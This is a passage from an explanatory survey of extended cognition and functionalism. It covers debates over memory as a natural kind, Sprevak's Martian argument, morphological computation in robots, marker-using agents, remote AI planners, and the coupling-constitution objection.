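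Rupert doubts the prediction, and denies that it would settle anything even if it came true. A word can organize research without naming a natural kind. For example, people can usefully talk about all the innovations that came out of Bell Labs without assuming they share some deep property. Wheeler would have to find a property that ordinary people have and that helps explain both how they remember and how the unusual person performs.

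Rupert offers a test for such properties. Scientists often begin with a simple model of a typical case and extend it to related cases by adding terms or adjusting parameters. If the models of several phenomena overlap in this way, the phenomena may belong to one generic kind. A phenomenon that the model can't be extended to cover belongs to a different kind. Rupert bets that human memory as a whole would fail this test. The systems behind skills, facts and personal episodes have little in common except that they produce what we call remembering and involve changes in the strength of associations. Such changes also occur in perception and after brain lesions. Rupert adds anecdotal evidence from a 2011 memory conference in York, where, as far as Rupert could tell, none of the hundreds of scientists reported research on memory in general.

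The block-copying experiment of Ballard and colleagues tests the generic notion more fairly than an imaginary patient does. Subjects looked back at the model less often when looking took more effort. To explain this, we need some notion of having a block's colour available, whether from the head or from the screen. A category that ignores location is therefore part of the explanation, but the explanation also needs the difference in effort between remembering and looking. A theory that mentioned only storage and retrieval would not predict the change. A defender of embedded cognition can also use the notion of available information without calling the screen a memory.

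Two equally coarse explanations may differ in what they place inside the mind. One is that Otto wanted to go to the museum and believed that it was on 53rd Street. Another is that he wanted to go, saw his note and so came to believe that it was there. Rupert proposes choosing between them by looking at more detailed models that account for more of people's behaviour, and he thinks these generally support the second explanation.

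Rupert's argument seems stronger, because Wheeler's example shows how psychologists might talk, not what their explanations would need. But Rupert's success also weakens an objection to extended cognition, because if memory in general isn't a natural kind, a notebook's failure to belong to that kind is no longer much evidence against counting the notebook as cognitive. Rupert therefore turns to whether a part belongs to a cognitive system, a question that doesn't require a general category of memory.

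### Sprevak's Martians

In 2009 Mark Sprevak argued that the coarser alternative is much worse than extended functionalists realize. He starts from what he calls the Martian intuition, that a creature could have a mind even if its body were made quite differently from ours. It might have green slime instead of neurons, and its reaction times, its ways of learning and the rate at which its pains fade might differ from ours. Functionalism has always been attractive partly because it allows for such creatures, but it can do so only if the roles are coarse enough to ignore these differences.

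Sprevak imagines a Martian that stores information as ink marks inside its head. When the Martian learns something, an internal process makes new marks, which the Martian consults later. If the roles are coarse enough for this Martian to have beliefs, they are also coarse enough for Otto, whose ink marks do the same thing in a notebook. By the parity principle, the difference in location doesn't matter. So functionalism implies that extended cognition is more than a possibility, since any real person who uses a notebook as Otto does has beliefs in it.

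Clark might welcome the argument up to this point, but Sprevak then finds an internal counterexample to each condition meant to limit how far the mind extends. One condition is that the subject trusts the information automatically, as Otto trusts his notebook, but a Martian could run a quick plausibility check on everything it recalled and still have beliefs. Another is that the information is easy to get at, as Otto's is, but a creature could have beliefs that were hard to retrieve. If an internal state can count as mental without meeting a condition, then by parity we can't require external states to meet it.

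Nothing then seems to exclude from Sprevak's cognitive processes a program on his desktop computer that calculates the dates of the Mayan calendar 5,000 years into the future. He has never run it, has never wondered about the Mayan calendar, and doesn't know the program is there. If he did want a date and explored the computer, he could find the program quickly. A Martian could have the same algorithm in its head as an accidental by-product of its genes, never having used it or been aware of it. Sprevak thinks we would count this as one of the Martian's cognitive processes. By parity, the program on the desktop is one of Sprevak's cognitive processes.

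Sprevak considers this conclusion absurd. It follows from functionalism, the Martian intuition and parity, so he must reject at least one of them. He finds the Martian intuition very plausible and thinks extended functionalists need parity, so he rejects functionalism. He suggests there may be no systematic answer to what makes a system mental.

### Moving the calendar into a head

Wheeler objects to the step in Sprevak's argument that puts the calendar program inside the Martian's head. Sprevak counts the program as cognitive there, although it was not cognitive on the desktop. Only its location has changed, and parity rules out treating something as cognitive because of its location. The Martian intuition doesn't justify this step, because it is only the intuition that a creature made of strange stuff can have mental states. It doesn't follow that everything in the creature's head is mental.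 Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, agrees, and points out that many processes in human brains merely regulate such things as breathing and digestion.

This is a good reply to the argument as Wheeler reconstructs it, but Wheeler raises a difficulty for it in a footnote. If we start with the Martian and then think of the desktop, we may have no misgivings about calling the Martian's unused program cognitive. The cases are supposedly the same, yet the order in which we consider them changes our judgment. Wheeler thinks this is because we fill in different details. On a desktop, we picture isolated software that anyone could delete. In a Martian, we picture a mechanism that evolved or developed along with the creature's perception, memory and reasoning and is already connected to them. If we imagine the desktop program with similar connections, perhaps through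 a brain implant linked to a wireless network, it no longer seems so crazy to call it cognitive.

Drayson turns this into a dilemma for Sprevak. The more thoroughly the Martian's program is connected to the rest of its mind, the less it resembles the desktop program, so parity doesn't apply. But if we connect the desktop program to its owner just as thoroughly, the conclusion is no longer absurd.

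Sprevak can still reply, because he described the Martian's program as an unused accident, and it isn't obvious how well connected the program would be. We could suppose that the date would simply occur to the Martian if it ever wondered, while the computer's owner would have to look for the program. The two systems would then behave differently, but counting this as a difference in their *roles* puts some detail back into the roles. Wheeler and Drayson need enough detail to exclude the desktop, but not so much that it excludes Martians. That seems reasonable, but they haven't shown how to choose that level of detail without consulting their intuitions about the cases.

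Drayson resists Sprevak in another way, arguing that he misunderstood what Clark and Chalmers's conditions were for. The conditions describe how Otto's notebook entries resemble ordinary beliefs, and Clark and Chalmers never offered them as tests for everything cognitive. Some of Sprevak's counterexamples do fail for this reason. For example, nobody can consciously access the visual system's information about the position of the eyes, but that information isn't a belief, so it need not be available as beliefs are. Drayson admits that supporters of extended cognition would still need to say what the relevant features are for every other kind of mental state.

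This reply doesn't affect the case of the Martian that double-checks its memories, since that Martian is supposed to have beliefs, but Wadham's point about the drumstick does. Sprevak shows that a belief can lack any one of Otto's features, but not that it can lack all of them, and the calendar program lacks nearly all of them. But Clark can't simply use this defence, because if a combination of missing features can exclude the calendar program, one might exclude Otto as well, and Clark has answered his critics only one feature at a time.

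*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* challenges the inference from possible Martians to coarse roles. A functionalist can set liberal conditions for having psychological states in general and stricter ones for having a *human belief*. Human beliefs might depend partly on their relations to human consciousness and deliberate judgment, while Martian states would have their own relations to one another. The marks in a human notebook might then lack the right relations to the owner's other states, and they have no relations to any Martian's states. On this view, Martians can have minds and functionalism can be true even though notebooks contain no beliefs. This defends functionalism against Sprevak's argument, but it doesn't help an extended functionalist who wants to say that Otto's notebook contains some of his beliefs.

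Psychofunctionalists can avoid the problem, since they want to explain human behaviour and need not accept the Martian intuition. Drayson argues that the Tetris case, which concerns a cognitive process, needs at most this kind of functionalism, whereas the Otto case concerns an everyday notion of belief and depends on common sense. So Sprevak's argument works, if at all, only against extended *minds*. Akagi (2009) likewise accuses Sprevak of confusing the two claims. But someone who turns to scientific psychology to escape the calendar program has to face Rupert's memory experiments. Rupert doesn't find it preposterous to say that Martians with very different mechanisms would have no memories, and suggests waiting until we find such Martians.

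Milojević (2013), in *Functionally Extended Cognition*, describes objections to functional roles at every level of detail. If the roles are too fine, no outside object plays them, and if they are too coarse, the result is absurd. If they are just right, critics complain that extended cognition follows trivially. This last complaint comes partly from Walter (2010), who argues in *Cognitive extension* that functionalism can't support extended cognition until we know independently what makes a process cognitive, and that once we know this, functionalism is superfluous. Wheeler agrees with the first claim, and uses an account of the cognitive to exclude the calendar program from Martian minds. The second claim seems too strong, because the account might itself be about causal roles, in which case functionalism would be part of it.

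### Fine detail outside the skin

Grain also matters to Adams and Aizawa's principle that distinctive processes have distinctive realizers. Wheeler answered it with the example of the enzymes that break down alcohol in fruit flies and vertebrates. The two enzymes do the same job in different ways if we describe that job as turning alcohol into acetaldehyde, but if we describe their chemical reactions, they do different jobs, each with its own distinctive realizer. Adams and Aizawa could defend their principle by always choosing the finer description, but it would then be true of practically anything, and we would learn nothing specific to neurons from it.

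They could more plausibly reply that they offered the principle only "roughly speaking", and that one exception does not refute a rough rule. But Wheeler has more than one exception in mind. Evolution has often produced the same function by separate routes and with different mechanisms, which biologists call functional convergence.

In any case, extended functionalists don't have to prefer coarse descriptions. Microfunctionalism, a position that Clark developed in 1989, defines a system by fine-grained mathematical relations among its parts. The model is a connectionist network of the kind to which O'Brien compared the brain. In a common version, a unit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ produces the output

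> y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the weights w₁, …, wₙ are the strengths of its connections and f is a fixed function. No single unit need stand for a word or an idea. Wheeler suggests that anything that deserves to be called cognitive may need to generalize and to cope with damage as these networks do, and that they may owe both abilities partly to their fine-grained organization. If so, some small functional details do help to separate cognitive systems from others, although the generation effect isn't one of them.

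The formula contains no term for neurons or for the unit's location. A chip that computed the same outputs from the same inputs could replace a unit without affecting the rest of the network, provided that the signals arrived in time. Wheeler imagines a person with a mobile device that runs connectionist software and contributes to their behaviour in a way that satisfies parity. Some of the fine-grained roles behind their flexible thinking would then be realized outside the skin. Phones that run neural networks are now common, but Wheeler stipulates the other condition, that the device is part of the person's cognitive system. The example therefore shows that fine grain is compatible with extension, but it doesn't show that anybody's phone is part of their mind.

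Rupert, too, allows that fine-grained roles can have different realizers. For example, a system can locate a sound using the distance between two receivers, which can be a person's ears or a robot's microphones. In each case the receivers belong to the system that locates the sound, so this is multiple realizability without extension. An external store with human learning curves and patterns of interference would be a harder case. Rupert grants that somebody might contrive one, but asks why these patterns are unavoidable in our own memories and optional in anything else we rely on. That is a fair question about notebooks, since Otto can always write more neatly or start a new page. It would have less force against a device that lost information at a human rate, with no way for its owner to prevent it.

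## Robots whose control is spread over body, surroundings and remote computers

The dispute over functional grain is partly about who describes the role. With a robot, engineers can specify beforehand what the machine has to do, such as stay upright or catch two balls, then remove a part and find out what the controller needs instead. This reveals what the part was doing, but it cannot prove that the part was cognitive, just as removing the paper could not in the multiplication example. Wheeler adds that robots could have counted against extended cognition. If machines that exploit their bodies and surroundings had consistently proved useless, the idea could not have got started.

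### Rubber mountings and swinging legs

Clark cites an industrial robot arm that fits small, highly engineered parts together. The controller of a rigid arm has to compare the camera image with the target, correct the aim and try again, often several times. Flexible rubber mountings let the arm yield along two spatial axes, so a part that arrives slightly off target slides into place and the controller only has to aim roughly. Donald Michie and Rory Johnston, whom Clark quotes, wrote that this works "just as if millions of tiny feedback adjustments" were going on in a rigid machine. Roboticists call this morphological computation, in which a body's shape and material do work that a controller would otherwise have to do by computing.

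Passive-dynamic walkers have no controller at all. They are sets of jointed legs, without motors, that walk down a gentle slope. The engineer Tad McGeer pioneered them in the late 1980s, and Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001), in *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees*, described the first three-dimensional one with two legs and knees. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, lands, and carries the machine over itself while the other leg swings. Every landing costs some energy, which the machine regains by moving downhill. If the legs have suitable lengths and masses, small disturbances die out. Suppose a push leaves a leg 4 degrees away from its usual angle at landing, and every step halves the error. After n steps the error is

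> eₙ = 4 × (½)ⁿ degrees,

so it shrinks to 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5. A controller could produce the same sequence by measuring the error at every step and ordering a correction, but nothing in the walker measures it.

Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, presented three robots that walk on level ground much as passive-dynamic walkers do, but with small power sources in place of gravity. Honda's humanoid Asimo, by contrast, actively controlled every joint angle at all times, which according to Machine Design's *They walk like men* demands very precise motors that respond faster than human muscle.

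Engineers compare walkers by their cost of transport:

> cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance travelled)

A person walking at a comfortable pace uses about 0.2 joules per newton of body weight per metre, and Asimo used about 3.2. Over 100 metres, a 50-kilogram walker would use about 9,800 joules at the human rate and about 157,000 at Asimo's. Andy Ruina, one of the designers of Cornell University's robot, told Machine Design that it rivals human efficiency. Asimo's gears probably wasted about half of its electrical energy, but that leaves most of the gap unexplained. Much of the rest presumably comes from forcing the joints along a planned path when the legs could have swung by themselves.

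These figures are only indirect evidence about control, because a robot can use little energy and still compute a lot. More directly, the three robots also use less control than other powered robots. A body like this can make learning easier too. *Towards a theoretical foundation for morphological computation with compliant bodies* (Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues, 2012) cites a walker built by Russ Tedrake and colleagues that could try out different ways of walking without losing its balance, which made learning to walk a much simpler problem. But such robots are less adaptable, because physical features such as shin length can't be reprogrammed. The Cornell robot and a similar one from Delft could only go forwards, as BioEd Online's *Robots toddle along with human efficiency* reported.

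### A network of springs as a computer

Hauser and colleagues theorize that a soft body can take over calculations unrelated to keeping it upright.

Many control problems consist in turning a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. For instance, the inputs might be the positions that a robot's hand should pass through, and the outputs the turning forces (torques) that its joints should apply. The right output often depends on earlier inputs as well as the present one, so something has to store them for a while. It may also depend on them nonlinearly, so that doubling an input does not simply double the output. Hauser and colleagues let a network of masses and springs deal with both difficulties. The inputs push some of the masses sideways. A spring takes time to settle, so its length at any moment carries traces of earlier pushes. The springs also stiffen as they stretch, which supplies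 the nonlinearity. The only other component is a readout that adds up the spring lengths:

> y(t) = w₁l₁(t) + w₂l₂(t) + … + wₙlₙ(t)

Here lᵢ(t) is the length of spring i at time t, and wᵢ is that spring's weight, a fixed number. Training sets the weights without changing the springs. The researchers record the spring lengths while the network responds to an input, then use linear regression to calculate the weights that bring y closest to the desired output. Unlike neural network training, this calculation cannot get stuck on a second-best answer. Engineers call a body used this way a physical reservoir.

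A toy body with two springs illustrates why the readout needs no memory of its own. Suppose the task is to report the *previous* push, and let u(t) be the present one. We measure each spring's length from its resting position. One spring follows the present push exactly, so l₁(t) = u(t). The other also keeps half of the push before, so l₂(t) = u(t) + ½u(t − 1). With the weights −2 and 2, the present push cancels out, and the readout is exactly u(t − 1):

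| Time | Push u | Spring l₁ | Spring l₂ | Readout −2l₁ + 2l₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The push is the same at times 2 and 4, but the right answers are 1 and 2, so no rule that used only the present push could give both. Real springs keep swinging and mix the traces of many pushes, so a readout needs many springs.

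One simulation by Hauser and colleagues used a network of 30 masses and 78 springs with randomly chosen properties. The inputs were the positions of a point moving along a figure of eight, and two readouts closely matched the torques needed to make a two-jointed robot arm trace the same figure. When the researchers removed the springs and applied linear regression directly to the positions, the outputs were badly wrong. Of 400 randomly generated networks, even the worst had a mean squared error below 0.001. Giving every spring in the best network the same properties made its error about 7,600 times larger. So nobody had to design the body for the task, but its springs had to differ from one another. In another simulation, the same network served three different tasks at once, with a separate readout for each.

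The comparison without springs is harsh because it removes all memory and all nonlinearity together. In place of the springs, the controller could use an ordinary program that stores the last few positions and feeds them to a neural network, which would presumably also work. The simulated spring network was also separate from the arm's body, receiving positions as forces and supplying torques to the arm. The simulation is therefore good evidence that soft matter can compute, but it doesn't show how much of its own control a soft arm could take over.

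Hauser and colleagues also rely on a theorem for a related design, in which separate springs supply the memory and a neural network supplies the nonlinearity. With enough sufficiently varied springs, such a device can approximate as closely as one likes any task in which the same inputs produce the same outputs whenever they arrive and the influence of old inputs fades. The theorem sets no limit on how many springs a given task might need. Because the influence of old inputs fades, such a body could not store a museum's address for a week, as Otto's notebook can. *The Role of Feedback in Morphological Computation with Compliant Bodies*, by Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues, extended the theory to periodic movements that a soft body generates by itself.

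### Whether a body that helps also computes

The philosopher Vincent Müller and the roboticist Matej Hoffmann objected in *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017) that bodies rarely compute anything. They argued that most of the usual examples are bodies that make control or perception easier. They reserved the term "morphological computation proper" for cases such as reservoir computing, in which someone uses the body to compute.

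The rubber mountings and the passive walkers make control easier. Hauser and colleagues remark that one could say a walker's body "computes" its balance, but this seems too generous. A marble in a bowl rolls to the lowest point, and we don't need to suppose that it calculates where that point is, even though a computer could. Likewise, no state of the rubber stands for the distance between the part and the hole. The spring network is different because engineers encode positions as forces and decode lengths as torques, so the lengths can be read as the answer to a definite question.

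Clark's remarks about sensors describe how the body can help with perception. If two eyes are a fixed distance apart, a program that judges depth can assume that distance instead of repeatedly working it out. In *Separating minimal from radical embodied cognitive neuroscience*, de Wit (2024) counts a robot cricket whose hearing apparatus is tuned to a mate's song as a case of morphological computation. By Müller and Hoffmann's standard, neither the eye spacing nor the ear tuning is a computation, although both reduce the computation needed elsewhere.

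How much this matters depends on the kind of functionalism, because causal roles need not be computational. On a coarse description, the rubber mountings and a feedback program have the same role, since both turn a misaligned part into an aligned one. On a finer description, only the program detects an error and calculates a correction. Müller and Hoffmann's argument is therefore a problem mainly for those who, like Wilson, describe the extended system as a computer. But functionalists who don't appeal to computation have to explain why the role is mental, because bones and tendons also have causal roles in walking.

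Clark hoped that one could measure the body's contribution, and in the book *Supersizing the Mind* (2008) drew on the work of Max Lungarella and Olaf Sporns, who applied information theory to data from robots. One of their measures, transfer entropy, captures how much one stream of data helps to predict another. For a motor command M and a sensor reading S, it is

> T(M → S) = H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Mₜ).

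H is uncertainty in bits, so the formula measures how much knowing the motor command reduces uncertainty about the next reading. For example, a robot might turn its head left or right at random and see a window on the left and a wall on the right. Without the motor command, the next image is equally likely to be either one, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. With the command, there is no uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If the neck jams, the image never changes and there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the transfer entropy falls to 0, even though the program that issues the commands can be the same in both cases.

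Lungarella and Sporns compared robots whose movements responded to their sensor readings with robots whose movements did not. Responsive movement gave the sensory data more statistical structure, which should make learning easier. In *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks* (2006), they also found that changing a robot's body altered the flow of information between its sensors, controller and motors. Scheier and Pfeifer's circling robot is a simple example of the same idea.

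These measures help us find where a body makes a difference, but they cannot always separate its contribution from that of its surroundings. Suppose a robot's finger and a block are each placed at random on the left or right of a table, and a touch sensor responds when they are on the same side. The finger's position alone gives no information about whether the sensor will respond, and neither does the block's, but the two together give 1 bit. That bit cannot be divided between the finger and the block, so we cannot give the body's share as a percentage. Counting bits also cannot settle Müller and Hoffmann's question, because information flows even through things that compute nothing, such as a window.

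### Memory on the ground

Brooks's office robots looked at the world to learn its present state. A robot can also learn about its own past this way if it leaves markers in its surroundings. *Externalizing Internal State* (1999) proposed moving some of a robot's internal states into such markers, so that the robot need not keep updating them.

Chung and Choe (2011), in *Emergence of Memory in Reactive Agents Equipped With Environmental Markers*, tested how far a simulated agent without inner memory could get by dropping markers. Their agents had feedforward neural networks, in which signals run from the sensors to the motors without any loops. The output of such a network depends only on the present input:

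> action = f(what the sensors detect now)

In the main task, an agent at the bottom of a screen moves left or right to catch two falling balls, one fast and one slow. It has five distance sensors. To catch both balls, it must go for the fast one first, and by then the slow one may be out of range. An agent without memory then cannot tell whether the slow ball is to its left, to its right, or absent.

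Chung and Choe gave some agents two extra sensors for markers on the ground and one extra output for dropping them. These agents act on

> action = f(what the sensors detect now, which markers are nearby),

and the markers depend on what the agent did earlier. So even when the distance sensors detect nothing, two different pasts can lead to two different movements. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which breeds successive generations of networks from the most successful ones, to set the strengths of the connections. Choe, Kwon and Chung (2012), in *Time, Consciousness, and Mind Uploading*, report that the agents with markers caught more than 90% of the balls. Agents with recurrent networks, whose loops provide an inner memory, did equally well. Plain feedforward agents caught about 50%. Markers also worked in a task in which agents searched for food on a two-dimensional surface.

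Without its markers, then, the controller needs some way of carrying information forward in time. Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues (2024), in *Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route*, compared how readily different ways of doing this evolve. They let evolution change the layout of the networks as well as the strengths of the connections, and ran it 150 times for each type, for up to 100 generations. Some networks could use delay lines, extra inputs that repeat what the sensors detected earlier. A run succeeded if it produced an agent that caught all four balls in two trials:

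| How the agent can carry information forward | Successful runs | Average generation of first success |
|---|---|---|
| markers on the ground | 100% | 11 |
| delay lines | 61–77%, depending on their number | 47–53 |
| recurrent connections | 36% | 59 |

When the researchers changed the speed of the balls, the agents with markers also coped best. In preliminary runs that allowed both markers and recurrent connections, the evolved agents relied heavily on markers, and the successful networks shown had at most one loop.

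Recurrent connections scored low because they were slow to evolve from a starting network that had none. They can still do the task well, since Chung and Choe's recurrent agents caught over 90% of the balls. The first generation already had marker sensors and an output for dropping markers, both with working connections, whereas its delay lines were present but switched off. Mahato and colleagues defend this head start by pointing out that animals could reuse existing senses and excretions. That is plausible for an animal that can already smell its own trail, but the head start makes the comparison less even than it appears from the table. Mahato and colleagues also expect markers to suit spatial tasks better than tasks such as remembering a sequence. If several agents share a space, each would have to distinguish its own markers from the others'.

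For an extended functionalist, these agents are in one respect a better example than Otto. The role is easy to state: something has to preserve information about the slow ball while it is out of range. One agent does this with an internal recurrent loop and another with a marker on the ground, and they catch balls equally well. Nobody can object that the marker lacks the generation effect, since the loop presumably lacks it too. An embedded theorist can still say that the marker is a cue, and that an agent with a feedforward network has no memory however well it performs. Even on that view, explaining why the agent turns back requires mentioning the marker, because it is the only trace of the past available to the agent.

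Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, propose a way to measure how much memory the surroundings take over. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made some different observation earlier. In their example, a reader called Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she sees the folded page later, she can be certain that she once saw it unfolded. In symbols, an observation o is an artifact of o′ if, for some earlier time t′,

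> P(o′ at time t′ | o at time t) = 1.

Martin and colleagues prove that a history H containing an artifact is longer than it needs to be. There is always a history H′ with one observation fewer that is just as good for predicting the next observation O:

> I(O; H) = I(O; H′)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Alice does not have to remember the unfolded page because the fold already implies it.

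To measure the saving, they use the number of adjustable weights as an agent's capacity. Suppose an agent with capacity C does at least as well among artifacts as an otherwise similar agent with a larger capacity C′ does without them. Then C′ − C is an upper limit on the memory that the surroundings supplied. They tested this with agents that learn by trial and error to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. A simple agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward when the shortest path was visible than one with 64 weights per action did without the path. The path therefore supplied memory equivalent to at most 48 weights per action.

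Part of the saving may have nothing to do with memory. For these simple agents, the number of weights was also the number of pixels they could see, so an agent with less capacity also had a smaller field of view. The researchers also found savings in some larger neural networks, all of which had the full view, so field of view cannot be the whole explanation. A more serious worry is that the researchers drew the path themselves. An agent that follows a path it has never walked is using it as a signpost, which we would not normally call a memory. Even random paths and landmarks sometimes reduced the capacity required, perhaps because they made places easier to tell apart.

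The fairest test is the experiment in which the agents left their own trails, which gradually faded. The saving was statistically significant only at a capacity of 256 weights, with weaker evidence at 400. The agents got no reward for leaving or following a trail, so the experiment is some evidence that an agent can come to rely on its own traces without anyone planning it, though the effect is less impressive than the one with a ready-made path.

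### A planner in a data centre

Robots that run on large AI models can do much of their decision-making on computers far from their bodies. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released a set of models that divide the work between the robot and remote computers. One of them, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and written instructions into movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes it as built on Gemma, the company's family of small models, and designed to run efficiently on local devices. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that it needs no internet connection and that engineers can fit it to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training.

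Another of the models, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles jobs with many steps. It can track its progress on live video and use tools such as Google Search. Google used it to direct Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. Developers reach ER 2 through Google Cloud and the Gemini API, according to SiliconANGLE, so its planning runs on Google's computers. If the connection fails, Spot can still keep its footing because its leg controller is on board, but it loses its planner. To work without the connection, Spot would have to carry a computer that could run such a model, or use a simpler plan.

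The functionalist's schema applies to Spot much as it applied to the multiplication on paper. Let M be the state of having reached the snack but still having to bring it back. M leads to a different next command than the state of still looking for the snack does. If the system S ends at Spot's casing, S may not contain M. The robot sends out video and receives commands, as the person with the pencil wrote down a number and later read it back. If S includes the remote computer, M is an internal state of S, the inputs are the request and the scene in front of the camera, and the output is fetching the snack.

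By the parity principle, distance alone is no reason to prefer the narrower system. If engineers could fit ER 2 into Spot's body, with the same connections and timing, everyone would count it as part of Spot's control system. Google has already moved other models on board. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* reported that an earlier On-Device model runs entirely on the robot and needs no cloud connection. One part of that model interprets the scene and decides what to do, another turns the decision into movement, and the cycle takes 250 milliseconds. Anyone who thinks the model became part of the robot only when it moved on board has to identify a relevant change other than its location.

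A remote connection can add delays and fail without warning, which affects what the remote part can do. An arm that has to react within a quarter of a second cannot wait for a slow network, but a plan to fetch a snack can arrive a second late without harm. A description of a role can include timing, so an extended functionalist can exclude a remote part from the cognitive system because it is too slow or unreliable. They would then also have to exclude an equally slow or unreliable computer inside the robot.

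Many customers can use ER 2 at once, so it would be odd to say that the whole service is part of Spot, or that every robot connected to it has the same mind. The process handling Spot's video and errand is a better candidate for a part of the system, because the state M belongs only to that process. The search engine is a weaker candidate, for reasons that Clark and Chalmers gave about the internet in 1998. ER 2 uses it only occasionally, and it holds hardly anything that ER 2 put there.

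Google has also demonstrated one planner dividing a task between a wheeled robot and a humanoid. An extended functionalist might treat both robots as parts of a single system. For the purposes of cognitive science, Clark defines the body by its function, as the place where a system senses, acts and gets access to outside resources. On this definition, a body can be scattered, and one intelligence can have several bodies. Each robot might still have its own controller for gripping, and there would then be two systems under a theory of gripping but one under a theory of the shared task. The schema permits this because it identifies a system only relative to a theory T.

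The boundary could also move while a robot is working. A humanoid might use a remote planner until it walked into a lift and lost its signal, then continue with its onboard model. If the planner had been part of its control system, the robot would have lost that part when the signal dropped. Extended functionalists accept the same consequence for Otto, who loses some of his beliefs if somebody steals his notebook.

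## When a coupled part of the world is a component and when only a cause

A robot that loses contact with its remote planner can't finish its errand. A toaster also stops when the electricity fails, but the generator isn't part of the toaster. Kaplan (2012) uses the toaster example in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* to distinguish a mechanism's components from its background conditions, which it needs but which aren't part of it. Someone who claims that the planner is part of the robot's control system has to explain how it differs from the generator.

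Adams and Aizawa complain that supporters of extended cognition often move straight from the first of these claims to the second:

1. An outside object has a causal link to a cognitive system (the two are "coupled").
2. Therefore the object is part of the cognitive system.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that we can't infer that an object is part of a cognitive system just because the two are causally coupled. They call this inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. It still fails when the link is closer, or when the system couldn't work without the object. Ned Block made a similar objection about perception in a 2005 review of Alva Noë's work. Our movements affect what we see, but Block denied that this makes them part of what realizes the experience.

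The objection is logically sound, but few supporters would defend the argument in this bare form. In the foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, Chalmers says that parts of the environment become parts of the mind if they are coupled to the brain in the right way. That leaves open what the right way is. One answer, the parity principle, depends on what the outside part does. Others have looked for an answer in the coupling itself.

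Haugeland treated things that interact densely enough as one system. Kaplan objects that density can't separate components from background conditions, since a toaster depends heavily on electric current, which isn't one of its components. Skilled movement may not need the dense interaction that Haugeland found between brain and hand. Kaplan cites a 2008 experiment in which signals from as few as 20 to 60 neurons were enough to make a prosthetic arm reach naturally.

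### Two agents with one neuron each

In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) tried to answer the objection with a simulation. They wanted an artificial nervous system that, while interacting with its surroundings, would do something mathematically impossible for it alone. The surroundings would then be hard to dismiss as an aid to a process that is complete without them.

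Two identical agents move on an empty, unlimited plane. Each has a round body with a motor on either side and two sound sensors, and emits a constant sound that its own sensors do not detect. Each agent's sound fades with the square of the distance. A listening agent's body muffles any sound that passes through it, so its two sensors usually receive different intensities. When the agents collide, they bounce off each other.

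Each agent's network follows the equation

> τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here sᵢ is the activity of neuron i, and τᵢ sets how slowly it changes. The term −sᵢ pulls the activity back towards zero. The sum adds up the signals from all the neurons, where wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, θⱼ is a fixed bias, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Iᵢ is the input from the sensors.

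The researchers began with three neurons per agent and used a genetic algorithm to set the connections. The algorithm selected agents that got close to each other and stayed close, as measured over ten trials with different starting positions. Once a reliable strategy had evolved, they disconnected one neuron and evolved the agents for a few dozen more generations to recover the lost performance. Then they did the same with another neuron. They had expected to need two neurons per agent, but one was enough. It controlled one motor while the other ran at a constant speed, and the agents spiralled towards each other until they collided.

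A single neuron with a constant input can't oscillate. Its equation is

> τ ds/dt = −s + wσ(s + θ) + I,

and the right-hand side depends only on s. To oscillate, the activity would have to pass through some value, say 0.5, on its way up and again on its way down. But the equation gives only one rate of change at 0.5. If that rate is positive, the activity always rises there, and if it is negative, the activity always falls. So the activity moves in one direction until it comes to rest. With two variables a cycle becomes possible, because the same value of one can go with different values of the other. Chaos, in which a system without any randomness never repeats itself and tiny differences grow, needs at least three variables if the system changes smoothly. This follows from the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem.

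In the interacting agents, neural activity went up and down without ever quite repeating. To find out whether this was chaos, Froese and colleagues estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, which measures how quickly two almost identical states move apart:

> gap at time t ≈ initial gap × e^(λt)

The gap grows if λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. For comparison they used two networks that the roboticist Randall Beer had studied earlier:

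| Network | Changing input | Largest Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
| one neuron, isolated | none | −0.414 |
| one neuron, agents interacting | sound that depends on both agents' movements | 0.091 |
| Beer's three neurons, isolated | none | 0.010 |
| Beer's two neurons | a rhythm from outside | 0.023 |

They also estimated from the record of one neuron's activity that the underlying system had three dimensions. The method plots each value in the record against earlier values. If the plot has too few axes, points that belong far apart can land next to each other, so the analyst adds axes until these false neighbours disappear. The mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, under fairly general conditions, such a plot reconstructs the behaviour of the whole system to which the recorded variable belongs. The estimate therefore describes that whole system and doesn't mean that the neuron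 had gained two variables. In the same way, one might estimate a dimension for the local weather from the record of a thermometer that contains only a single column of mercury.

The simulation has eight variables, since each agent has a neural activity, two coordinates and a heading. The estimate of three describes the pattern these variables settle into together. Each neuron still has one variable and follows the same equation as before, but its input now varies.

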